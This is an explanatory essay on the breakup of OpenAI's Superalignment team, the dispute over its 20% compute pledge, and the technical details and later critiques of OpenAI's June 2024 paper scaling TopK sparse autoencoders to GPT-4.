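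Breaking up a safety team doesn't necessarily harm its research. Several safety experts told The Information's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* (2024) that separating Superalignment from the rest of the company might have been a mistake from the start, because it can set safety staff and everyone else against each other. Axios noted that Google and Meta had also spread out their safety teams, while critics argued that a dedicated team is better placed to get resources and a say in decisions. Interpretability research could benefit if the change put researchers closer to the people building the newest models, but it could also suffer because researchers in a product-minded group have to compete with the product for chips. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had been the only team member with enough standing to win that competition.

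### The dispute over computing power

In posts on 17 May, Leike complained that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* (2024) reproduces the posts.

Four days later Kahn published a much more specific account, based on about half a dozen anonymous sources. All of them said that the team never got close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received far less, through the ordinary budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between reviews could ask for "flex" compute, but leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Five sources said that access got worse after the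 attempt to remove Altman, but another disagreed, saying the problem had existed from the beginning.

One of the sources also said that nobody had ever defined the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The team didn't know which of these it had been promised:

| Reading of the pledge | First year | Second year | Third year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
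| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost no compute by May 2024 and still have kept its pledge. The pledge also covered only the compute the company had secured by July 2023, so it became a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips.

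OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman had publicly replied to Leike that there was "a lot more to do", and on 18 May Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted a longer response that he and Altman had both signed. They wrote that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns, and called for rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on how to make future ones safe. That approach would not suit long-term interpretability research, although it could still include methods that helped with testing.

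OpenAI gave a more direct answer that summer, after five senators asked whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage it was devoting to safety. Their letter is on the website of Senator Schatz's office. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise to put 20% towards safety research over several years, NDTV reported. He said the company had always meant the pledge for safety work in general, not for one team.

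The 2023 announcement supports only half of Kwon's account. OpenAI did write that it expected "many teams" to contribute, so the Superalignment team had no clear claim to the whole 20%. But OpenAI pledged the compute for aligning superintelligence, and described safety work on current models such as ChatGPT as separate and additional. Under Kwon's account, that work could count towards the 20%. Outsiders can't check the pledge on either reading without a breakdown of how much compute each team used and for what.

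It is also hard to tell how much the shortage hurt interpretability. Kahn's sources spoke about the team as a whole, and the only result Kahn mentions is a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. The interpretability researchers evidently got enough compute to train an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Scaling up further would have taken much more compute. OpenAI thought that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features, and even one billion is more than 60 times as many as this autoencoder had.

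### The nine authors

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), published in June, has a title-page footnote attributing the project to the "Superalignment Interpretability team", whose parent team no longer officially existed. The title page lists Leo Gao as the primary contributor and three others as core contributors, and an appendix describes what each person did.

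| Author | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Leo Gao (primary) | Training code, GPT-4 infrastructure, most experiments on scale and design |
| Tom Dupré la Tour (core) | Comparisons with rival designs, refinements to the scaling formulas |
| Henk Tillman (core) | Automatic explanations, search for interesting and safety-related features |
| Jeffrey Wu (core) | Effects of removing latents, management of the core researchers |
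| Gabriel Goh | Suggestion of the rule that limits how many latents are active |
| Rajan Troll | Advice on optimization, scaling and systems |
| Alec Radford | Advice on scaling and on one of the quality tests |
| Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever | Leadership of the Superalignment team |

Leike and Sutskever were the two authors who had left by 6 June. The appendix credits them with running the team, but not with any experiment, code or idea specific to the project. If Kahn's sources are right, Sutskever had not been involved with the team since the previous November. Their authorship is therefore poor evidence of how much the project depended on them day to day. They may have mattered more for protecting its budget.

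The earlier departures had affected another Superalignment project more. A reader commenting on the post that reproduces Leike's thread counted four departures among the twelve people who wrote its December 2023 paper: Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Leike and Sutskever. The sparse-autoencoder project still had all four of its main researchers when its own paper came out. Wu had left by late August, as had Steven Bills, the first author of the 2023 neuron paper.

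### What the release date is evidence of

OpenAI presented the paper as a research advance. Its announcement lists the four main researchers as authors. It mentions neither the resignations nor the Superalignment team, which had done the work and been broken up three weeks before the announcement. Leike and Sutskever appear in a list of twelve people whom the company thanks. They were not singled out by this placement, since Goh, Troll and Radford are in the same list.

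Some press coverage also focused on the result. Tom's Guide's *Nobody knows how ChatGPT thinks* described it as a first step towards decoding what happens inside such models. In *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, a blog post from the day of the release, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted that two of the nine authors had left OpenAI within the past month, and compared the paper with a similar result that Anthropic had announced a few weeks before. OpenAI may have timed the release to answer its critics or to respond to Anthropic, but there is no good evidence for either, and the paper may simply have been ready.

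The major interpretability paper released in June does not show that the research survived the events of May. It came out only 20 days after the reported dissolution of the Superalignment team, and the project included training runs on models of many sizes, comparisons with several competing designs, a set of 61 test tasks and a public website for browsing features. Nearly all of that work must have been under way while the team still existed. OpenAI had also released sparse autoencoders for small models in March, so the group had been working towards the paper for some time.

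Some work continued until close to the release. The paper cites the Anthropic result several times and uses its test for whether a latent is dead, meaning that it has stopped activating. Unless the researchers had seen Anthropic's paper early, they were still revising their own in the last few weeks. OpenAI at least let them finish the paper and then promoted it. This is slight evidence of goodwill towards the research, but finishing a paper takes far less time and computing power than starting the next project.

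OpenAI may have continued the research after dissolving the team. Kokotajlo's account suggests that it kept at least some of the researchers on the same problem. He also told Goldman that about 14 of some 30 people working on the safety of future, highly capable AI had left by August, and that there was a "chilling effect" on publishing research about its risks. Kokotajlo was a critic who had resigned in protest, and sparse autoencoders are a less awkward subject for a company than forecasts of catastrophe. Still, if he is right, OpenAI's later publications may leave out some of its researchers' work.

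OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it hoped the features would be useful for monitoring and steering language models, and that it planned to test this on its frontier models. This statement is a better clue to its intentions than the announcement's date.

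## How the June 2024 paper trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4

OpenAI needed a way to find GPT-4's features before it could use them to monitor or steer the model. In early 2024, most sparse autoencoders were small and ran on small language models. Larger ones tended to leave many of their latents unused, and controlling how many were active at once took a lot of trial and error. Much of the June paper is about fixing these two problems.

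Gao and colleagues read GPT-4's residual stream at a layer five sixths of the way through the model, aiming for a point where it would contain many features but not yet be specialized for predicting the next token. They gave GPT-4 text in pieces of 64 tokens, which they admit may be too short to bring out its most interesting behaviour. Each token yields a list of numbers, *x*. The researchers subtracted the list's average from every number and scaled the result to length 1, so that tokens with unusually large activations would not dominate training. In most layers of GPT-2 small, for example, the first token of a text has activations more than ten times as large as those of other tokens.

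### The standard design and its penalty

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns *x* into *n* latent activations, and a decoder, which rebuilds *x* from them. The researchers used a design from Anthropic's 2023 work as their baseline:

*z* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *p*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *p*

*z* is the list of latent activations, and *x̂* is the rebuilt version of *x*. The encoder subtracts *p*, a typical activation, from *x* and multiplies by *E*, which has one row for each latent, to measure how closely the input matches each row. The offset *c* gives each latent its own threshold, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. Each column of *D* is the direction that one latent adds to the rebuilt activations, scaled by that latent's activation. The decoder then adds *p* back.

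Training adjusts all four to reduce this loss:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations times a coefficient λ that the researcher chooses. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more latents than dimensions could copy its input almost perfectly by using many latents at once, none of which would have to be meaningful.

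Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, known as L0. But that number changes in whole steps, and the usual training methods can only directly reduce quantities that change smoothly. The L1 penalty therefore applies to the total activation instead.

The penalty also lowers the activation of every active latent, including the ones that ought to be active. Suppose the input contains one feature at strength *a*, and one latent has exactly the right direction for it, with length 1. If the latent's activation is *z*, the loss is (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is lowest at *z* = *a* − λ/2. With *a* = 4 and λ = 1, its activation is 3.5 instead of 4.

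Gao and colleagues checked for this shrinkage in trained autoencoders. They kept the same latents active on each token and recalculated their activations to give the best reconstruction. In the L1 autoencoders, the recalculated activations were higher on average than the original ones.

The penalty is also awkward to tune, because λ doesn't set the number of active latents. A researcher has to pick a value, train the autoencoder, count the active latents and try again. Comparing two designs fairly means repeating this for both until their counts match. For the baseline on GPT-2 small, the researchers tried five values of λ and four learning rates. They also reset the decoder directions to length 1 after each training step, because an autoencoder can otherwise lower its penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate.

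### Keeping only the *k* largest latents

The researchers dropped the penalty and used a rule that Makhzani and Frey had proposed in 2013. It keeps the *k* largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero:

*z* = TopK(*E*(*x* − *p*))

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

The decoder stays the same. The researcher now chooses the number of active latents directly, and nothing pulls their activations down.

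This example uses invented numbers. The stream has three dimensions, and the autoencoder has six latents and *k* = 2. The offset is zero, each latent's encoder row equals its decoder direction, and the input (4, 1, 3) is left unscaled to keep the arithmetic simple. Latent 5 has the direction (0, −0.6, 0.8), so its encoder value is 0 − 0.6 + 2.4 = 1.8. The last two columns show the activations that would minimize the loss with an L1 penalty.

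| Latent | Direction | Encoder value | TopK, *k* = 2 | L1, λ = 1 | L1, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rebuilt input | | | (4, 0, 3) | (3.5, 0.5, 2.5) | (3, 0, 2) |
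| Squared error | | | 1 | 0.75 | 3 |

TopK keeps latents 1 and 3 and rebuilds the input as (4, 0, 3), missing only the 1 in the middle. With λ = 1, the L1 version has a slightly lower error but uses three latents. Raising λ to 2 leaves the same two latents active as TopK but shrinks them to 3 and 2, making the squared error three times TopK's.

In autoencoders with 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower error than the L1 design at the same sparsity, and its advantage grew with the number of latents. It also beat ProLU, which sets activations below a learned threshold to zero, and did about as well as the Gated design, which calculates whether a latent is active separately from how active it is. Shrinkage explains only part of TopK's advantage over L1. When Gao and colleagues recalculated the L1 activations to correct for shrinkage, the L1 autoencoders improved but still had a higher error than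 TopK.

TopK has two drawbacks. It uses exactly *k* latents on every token, although some tokens presumably carry more information than others. The researchers would have preferred to set only the average and let the number vary from token to token. An autoencoder also adapts to the *k* used in training. Raising *k* slightly afterwards improves the reconstruction, but raising it further makes the reconstruction much worse. To prevent this, the researchers trained with two values at once, adding one eighth of the loss at 4*k* to the loss at *k*. The resulting autoencoder worked across the whole range, though slightly less well at *k* itself.

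### Latents that stop activating

With TopK, a latent outside the top *k* has no effect on the reconstruction of that token, so training on the token doesn't adjust it. In the example, training on the input (4, 1, 3) doesn't adjust latents 2, 4, 5 and 6. This is harmless if they are in the top *k* on other tokens, but a latent that is never in the top *k* is never adjusted and stays useless.

The researchers counted a latent as dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens. In their tests of an autoencoder with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. Dead latents use memory and computing time, and the reconstruction is much worse than the autoencoder's size would suggest.

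One remedy is to start training with each latent's encoder row pointing in the same direction as its decoder column. Each latent then responds most strongly to inputs that its own direction can help rebuild, so it is useful from the start. The researchers matched the two only at initialization and let training move them apart. Matching them also lowered the error substantially.

The other is an auxiliary loss, which gives dead latents the job of rebuilding whatever the active ones missed:

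*e* = *x* − *x̂*

auxiliary loss = ‖*e* − *ê*‖²

total loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + (1/32) × auxiliary loss

Here *e* is the remaining error, and *ê* is its reconstruction from the dead latents with the largest encoder values, typically 512 of them. In the example, TopK leaves an error of (0, 1, 0). If latent 5 is dead, it would currently contribute 1.8 × (0, −0.6, 0.8), or about (0, −1.1, 1.4), which matches the error poorly. Training therefore turns it towards the middle dimension, where the active latents leave the error. After enough of these adjustments, its encoder value can reach the top *k* on some tokens, and ordinary training then updates it.

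The auxiliary loss adds only about 10% to the computation, because the encoder has already calculated the values it needs. In the largest runs, the loss very occasionally came out as an invalid number, and the researchers then set it to zero to keep the run from collapsing.

With both remedies, 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead. The researchers' baselines, which used the older L1 design, had about as few dead latents as their TopK autoencoders, or fewer, because of other tricks such as restarting dead latents several times during training. But those baselines were much smaller, so the comparison doesn't show how well the older tricks would have worked with 16 million latents.

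### How the error falls with scale

Gao and colleagues trained many smaller autoencoders to learn how reconstruction error depends on size. They divided each autoencoder's error by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 means a perfect reconstruction and 1 means no better than that guess.

The first formula relates the error to computing power. It comes from choosing, for each budget, the size and length of training that give the lowest error. As Gao and colleagues fitted it for GPT-4:

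*L*(*C*) = 0.09 + 0.056 × *C*^(−0.084)

*C* is the compute used to train the autoencoder, as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. More compute does not lower the 0.09, and halving the rest of the error takes almost 4,000 times as much compute. The formula gives an error of 0.27 at a millionth of GPT-4's compute and 0.24 at a hundred-thousandth. If the formula held far beyond the range the researchers tested, an autoencoder that took as much compute to train as GPT-4 would still have an error of about 0.15.

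The researchers had doubts about this way of measuring progress. Stopping training at the most efficient point makes sense for a language model, which is useful for its predictions. But the useful part of an autoencoder is its latents, and a larger autoencoder can reach a low error more easily without having better latents. They therefore also trained autoencoders until the error stopped improving. For GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew roughly as *n*^0.65, where *n* is the number of latents, so ten times as many latents needed about 4.5 times as many tokens.

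The compute needed for training rises faster than the number of tokens, because each token also takes more compute to process in a larger autoencoder. If compute per token is proportional to the number of latents, fully training an autoencoder with ten times as many latents takes about 45 times as much compute. By the same rule, an autoencoder with a billion latents would need about 900 times as much as one with 16 million, if both were fully trained. The real figure could be higher, because the researchers expect the token rule to fail at some point. If it held indefinitely, each latent would end up with almost no tokens to learn from. They suggest reducing the compute by combining autoencoders with mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of a network on each token.

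Another formula gives the error of a fully trained autoencoder from its number of latents and its *k*:

*L*(*n*, *k*) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *n* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

The first part is the error that more latents can remove. Because of the term that multiplies ln *k* by ln *n*, extra latents help more when *k* is larger. The second part is the floor, which depends only on *k* and falls slightly as *k* rises.

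Take 131,072 latents and *k* = 32. Then ln *n* is 11.78 and ln *k* is 3.47. The first exponent is −0.50 + 0.90 − 0.20 − 1.72 = −1.52, which gives 0.22. The second is −1.32 − 0.29 = −1.61, which gives 0.20. The predicted error is 0.42. The same calculation gives the other entries here:

| Latents | *k* = 32 | *k* = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
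| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The lower rows are extrapolations, since the autoencoders used for the fit had fewer than a million latents. The formula also applies only when *k* is small compared with the number of dimensions in the stream, because an autoencoder with *k* close to that number can reconstruct almost anything. In GPT-2 small, whose stream has 768 dimensions, the trends no longer held at *k* = 512, and many latents were active much of the time.

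The floor surprised the researchers. Language models have one because text is partly unpredictable, but a large enough autoencoder can in principle rebuild any activation. Even so, the formulas fitted much better with a floor. The researchers say they don't fully understand why, but they guess that the activations contain something close to random noise, which latents can capture only very inefficiently. To test this, they trained autoencoders on pure noise with 768 dimensions. The error fell as *n*^(−0.04), compared with about *n*^(−0.26) for GPT-2 small's activations. Ten times as many latents therefore cut the error by about 9% on noise and about 45% on GPT-2 small. A component that improves this slowly would look like a floor over the range they tested.

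The researchers also compared language models of different sizes from a series built the same way as GPT-4, keeping *k* at 32. Larger models required more latents to reach a given error, and each increase in latents helped less. OpenAI would have needed larger autoencoders to keep the same quality of reconstruction on GPT-4's successors.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) explains that an autoencoder's error can fall even if it isn't finding more features. In the simplest case, every feature is either present or absent, and each additional latent captures the next most common one. If the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to *i*^(−(1+α)), the error with *n* latents falls as *n*^(−α), a smooth curve like the one OpenAI found.

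But some features may take a continuous range of values, such as the points on a circle. An autoencoder can keep lowering its error by assigning more latents to the same circle, each covering a shorter arc. If the error on such a feature falls as *m*^(−β) with *m* latents, and β is smaller than α, covering the common features more finely eventually reduces the error more than finding rare ones does. When all the features are of this kind, the number found grows only as *n*^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, ten times as many latents would find only about 5.4 times as many features. In one of the paper's simulations, a single feature of this kind took so many latents that an autoencoder with 100 million of them found only 3 million features.

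The error follows a smooth curve in both cases, so OpenAI's scaling laws can't show which one applies to GPT-4. Michaud and colleagues don't settle the question for real models either, but they found a reason for optimism. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they might in a real model, the autoencoders soon stopped gaining from extra latents and did not tile the shape.

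### The run with 16 million latents

The largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues used values of *k* from 32 to 512 in their scaling experiments on GPT-4, but the text of the paper doesn't state which value they used for the largest autoencoder.

OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-4's residual stream. If it were 12,288, as in GPT-3, the encoder and decoder together would contain nearly 400 billion weights, more than twice as many as GPT-3. No single chip could hold that many, so the researchers split the autoencoder into 512 pieces of about 32,000 latents each. But the top *k* latents had to be the largest across all the pieces, so on every token the pieces had to exchange their leading candidates before any could continue. To reduce this traffic, the researchers capped the number of candidates each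 piece could send.

Some of the usual ways of dividing a large model among chips did not help. One common method puts different layers on different chips, but an autoencoder has very few layers. The researchers instead used much larger batches, usually 131,072 tokens, compared with 2,048 or 4,096 in earlier work. Larger batches reduced the share of time the chips spent communicating, and did not increase the final error as long as the researchers adjusted the other settings.

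Sparsity also reduced the computation needed for training. The encoder has to calculate a value for every latent to find the *k* largest. The rest are then set to zero, so later steps can skip them. The researchers wrote their own low-level code to skip these zeros in the decoder and in all the calculations that adjust the weights. In theory, this makes training up to six times as fast, because the encoder's first pass is the only large multiplication left at full size. With 16 million latents, a batch of 131,072 tokens still produces about 2 trillion encoder values, and these took up much of the memory. At the largest sizes, a straightforward implementation could be ten times slower than the researchers' code.

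The researchers say compute constraints made them stop training this autoencoder before its error stopped improving. This is weak evidence that the Superalignment team's shortage of compute affected interpretability, because a run this large might have stopped early even at a company that gave safety research more compute. In the paper, the researchers thank David Farhi for supporting the project after the team's leaders left.

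The largest autoencoder isn't a clean test of the scaling laws because the researchers stopped training it early. The formula for fully trained autoencoders doesn't apply to it, and more training would have lowered its error. When the researchers put the autoencoder's reconstructions back into GPT-4, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

### What OpenAI released

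OpenAI shared the training code, a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small and a website for browsing latents. The code repository, *Sparse autoencoders*, has a licence that lets anyone reuse and modify the software. Its example code covers five places within a layer, including the attention output and the residual stream. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* shows one of the larger autoencoders, which has 131,072 latents for a 768-dimensional residual stream, or about 170 latents per dimension.

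OpenAI released far less for GPT-4. The repository lists no GPT-4 autoencoder, so outsiders can look at examples of its latents but cannot run it. At launch, the viewer included only 65,536 of the 16 million latents, about 0.4%. It showed their activations on the Pile, a public text dataset, instead of on OpenAI's internal training data.

OpenAI did not release the weights of the GPT-4 autoencoder. They would have been of limited use to anyone else, because they work only on GPT-4's activations, which OpenAI does not share. They would also have revealed the width of GPT-4's residual stream. Outside researchers could repeat the experiments on GPT-2 small and use the training method on other models, but they could not verify the results for GPT-4.

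### Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic had published similar work on 21 May 2024, sixteen days earlier. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic was offering to customers at the time. The two companies' largest autoencoders compare as follows:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
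|---|---|---|
| Model studied | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Place in the residual stream | Five sixths of the way through | Middle layer |
| Latents | 16 million | 34 million |
| Latents still active | About 15 million | About 12 million |
| Control of sparsity | Fixed number per token | L1 penalty |

Anthropic's autoencoder had about twice as many latents in total as OpenAI's, but nearly two thirds of them were dead, according to Gao and colleagues, so OpenAI's had more working latents. That makes a good case for OpenAI's methods for reducing dead latents, though the models, the layers and the rest of the training also differed. It doesn't show that OpenAI found more features, since several latents can cover parts of the same feature.

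Anthropic's autoencoder had no fixed *k*. *Mono Semanticity in Claude 3 Sonnet*, a reader's notes on Anthropic's paper, gives an average of fewer than 300 active latents per token. Both companies used scaling laws. Anthropic's researchers tracked a combination of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty, so their results depended on the penalty's weight. OpenAI's researchers could hold *k* fixed and track reconstruction error alone.

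Anthropic put more emphasis on what the features were and how they could be used. Templeton and colleagues reported that features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, even though the autoencoders were trained only on text. They also used features to steer Claude's behaviour. OpenAI's researchers found some GPT-4 latents that responded to one concept in several languages, but they described steering only GPT-2 small.

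## How good the features were, by the paper's own tests and later ones

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still have useless latents. Gao and colleagues give an extreme example: with unlimited latents and only one active at a time, an autoencoder could assign a latent to every possible activation. It would reconstruct them all perfectly but reveal nothing about the model. They therefore also tested how well the language model predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction, whether latents match concepts people already know, whether simple rules predict when a latent activates, and how concentrated each latent's effects on the output are. Their reported results for the last two tests come from GPT-2 small.

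### Running GPT-4 on the reconstruction

The first test swaps the autoencoder's reconstruction into the residual stream while the model is running and measures how much worse the model's predictions get. Earlier work usually compared this damage with the damage from replacing the activations with zeros:

share recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

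The autoencoder with 16 million latents scores 98.2% on this measure. Zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the loss. For example, if the original loss were 2 and the loss with zeros were 12 (both invented numbers), a score of 98.2% would mean a loss of 2.18. Language models improve so slowly with extra compute that a gap of 0.18 can be equivalent to losing a large share of the training compute.

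Gao and colleagues preferred to measure the compute needed to train a model with the same loss, which gives the figure of a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder therefore scores 98.2% on one scale and 10% on the compute scale, which is more informative for safety work. The latents leave out information that makes a real difference to GPT-4's predictions, and a researcher who looks only at the latents won't see it.

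### Looking for known concepts

For the second test, the researchers collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a product review is positive, which language a text is in, or whether a named person is still alive. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, on each latent separately:

probability of "yes" = σ(*w* *zᵢ* + *b*)

Here *zᵢ* is the value of latent *i* before TopK, *w* and *b* are fitted to the task, and σ turns any number into a probability. The score for a task is the average of −ln(probability given to the right answer), using the latent that does best. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score about 0.69.

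The best single dimensions of GPT-4's residual stream averaged 0.60. The autoencoders beat that and kept improving during training, although they weren't trained to match these concepts. In the largest autoencoder, the matching latents began to develop after about 10 billion of the 40 billion training tokens. On GPT-2 small, TopK autoencoders generally did better than the older L1 ones.

Single dimensions are a weak baseline, though. Outside researchers later used a much stronger one, a probe that reads the whole residual stream. The test also depends on GPT-4 representing the listed concepts in a natural way, and Gao and colleagues call the results "quite noisy".

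### Why GPT-4 did not write the explanations

For the third test, OpenAI already had its 2023 method of scoring explanations with GPT-4, but Gao and colleagues didn't rely on it because it gives high scores to explanations that are too broad. One unit they describe activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but the explanation "stop" still gets a high score. The problem is worse in larger autoencoders, whose latents activate less often and on more specific patterns. Catching such mistakes requires running GPT-4 on a lot of text where the explanation predicts activity but the latent is inactive, which was too expensive. The researchers did use the older method to score 400 random latents from each of several GPT-2 small autoencoders, but found it hard to see any trend in the results.

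The researchers mainly used Neuron to Graph, a method that takes less compute and explains each latent with rules instead of sentences. It starts with a passage that activates the latent and finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces each remaining token with a filler, and if the latent still activates, that position becomes a wildcard. The method builds each latent's rules from up to 16 activations. The researchers then measured the rules' precision and recall, as Huang and colleagues had done for the 2023 explanations.

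Rules for TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of rules for L1 latents, and only slightly lower precision. Scores varied widely between latents, and the paper shows one rule with 97% precision and 56% recall and another with 6% precision and 5% recall.

The researchers also ran GPT-2 small with the rules' predictions in place of the real latent activations. At best, the model did better than one that predicts each token only from the token before it. But as Gao and colleagues acknowledge in the later conference version, the rules left most of the reconstruction unexplained. This result is a lower limit on how explainable the latents are, because the rules capture only simple patterns of tokens. For example, no short list of such patterns would cover a latent OpenAI highlighted that responds to phrases about people or things being flawed.

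### How concentrated the effects are

The last test looks at what a latent does to the output. The researchers removed one latent at a time and recorded the change in the score of every token in the vocabulary, at the current position and later ones, for 16 positions in all. At each position they subtracted the median change, because raising every score equally makes no difference to the probabilities. They then calculated the share of scores that the latent effectively changes:

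effective share = (Σ|*dⱼ*|)² / (*m* × Σ*dⱼ*²)

Each *dⱼ* is one change and *m* is the number of changes. With four scores, changes of 3, 0, 0 and 0 give 9 / (4 × 9), or 25%, while four changes of equal size give 100%.

Removing a latent gave 10–14%, compared with 60% for removing one dimension of the residual stream and about 64% for random numbers. The effects of removing a latent are therefore much more concentrated, but still spread over many tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so 10% over 16 positions is about 80,000 scores.

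Autoencoders with more latents generally did better on all four tests. The best number of active latents, *k*, was less clear. Raising *k* made the rules worse but improved the probe results and concentrated the effects. This changed when *k* reached 512 on GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. There, the probe results got worse and the effects became less concentrated.

### The limits OpenAI admitted

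Most latents in the GPT-2 small autoencoders looked interpretable to the researchers, even when they checked random activations instead of the strongest ones. One latent activates when an unexpected token breaks a repeated pattern and makes further breaks more likely. Another activates inside nested quotation marks and promotes the tokens that close them. When the researchers set a profanity latent to negative values, GPT-2 small produced much less profanity, though it still copied some swear words from the prompt.

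Latents in GPT-4 covered more complex ideas, such as algebraic rings, but were also harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues write that a large fraction of random activations, "especially in GPT-4", did not yet fit a single meaning. OpenAI warned that many latents had no clear pattern or also activated on unrelated text. The autoencoder covered only one layer of GPT-4, so it couldn't show how the model computes a feature or how later layers use it.

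The researchers thought that better techniques and greater scale might clean up the mixed latents, but outside tests soon gave reasons to doubt that greater scale would help. Outsiders couldn't run the GPT-4 autoencoder, so they worked with much smaller open models, often using Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models.

### Latents that miss some of their own examples

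*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) described a flaw that comes from sparsity. It appears when one feature always accompanies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so a reader would expect two latents to activate on it, one for "short" and one for "starts with S".

An autoencoder can lower its loss by using a single latent for two features that occur together, such as "starts with S" and the word "short". Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 each. Two separate latents need a total activation of 2, while a single latent that points along the sum of the two directions needs only √2, or about 1.41, and rebuilds the input just as well. The L1 penalty is therefore lower with the single latent. TopK has no such penalty, but the combined latent takes up one of the *k* places instead of two, which frees a place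 for another latent. In both cases, the "starts with S" latent learns not to activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

They first produced it on purpose, using four invented features and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, each latent recovered one of them. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the latent for the first stopped activating whenever the second was present.

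Researchers found a latent in Gemma Scope that seems to represent "starts with S". It activates on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a latent for that word activates instead. The "short" latent's direction overlaps with "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as the main latent's does, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of the spelling information. Removing the "short" latent hurt the model's ability to name the first letter. Removing it no longer had a significant effect after the researchers took the "starts with S" part out of its direction.

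Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including TopK ones they trained on Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. None of the Gemma Scope autoencoders identified first letters as well as an ordinary probe on the whole residual stream.

Spelling has little to do with safety, and the researchers chose it because the right answers are easy to check. But many important concepts also contain narrower ones, as lying includes lying about money. If the autoencoder has a latent for lies about money, its latent for lying in general may miss those lies, and looking at the general latent's strongest activations would not reveal the omission.

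The best remedy for absorption so far is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which has to rebuild the activations with its first few latents alone, then with a larger group, and so on. The early latents can't leave gaps for specialized ones to fill, because they also have to work without them. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that this design greatly reduces absorption but makes reconstruction slightly worse.

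### Different features from the same data

If an autoencoder finds the features that a model uses, training it twice should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a pair as shared if the two latents' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

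Autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the small model Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their latents. With 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share fell to 30%. Across nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. Many unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar latent in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of words.

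TopK autoencoders were less reproducible than L1 ones, even at the same sparsity. Overlap between runs fell as the number of latents grew and rose with longer training. The GPT-4 autoencoder used TopK, was over 100 times as large as any of these autoencoders, and stopped training early, so all three trends suggest that a second run would have produced a rather different set of latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the latents are a useful way to break down a model's activity, but not a definitive list of its features.

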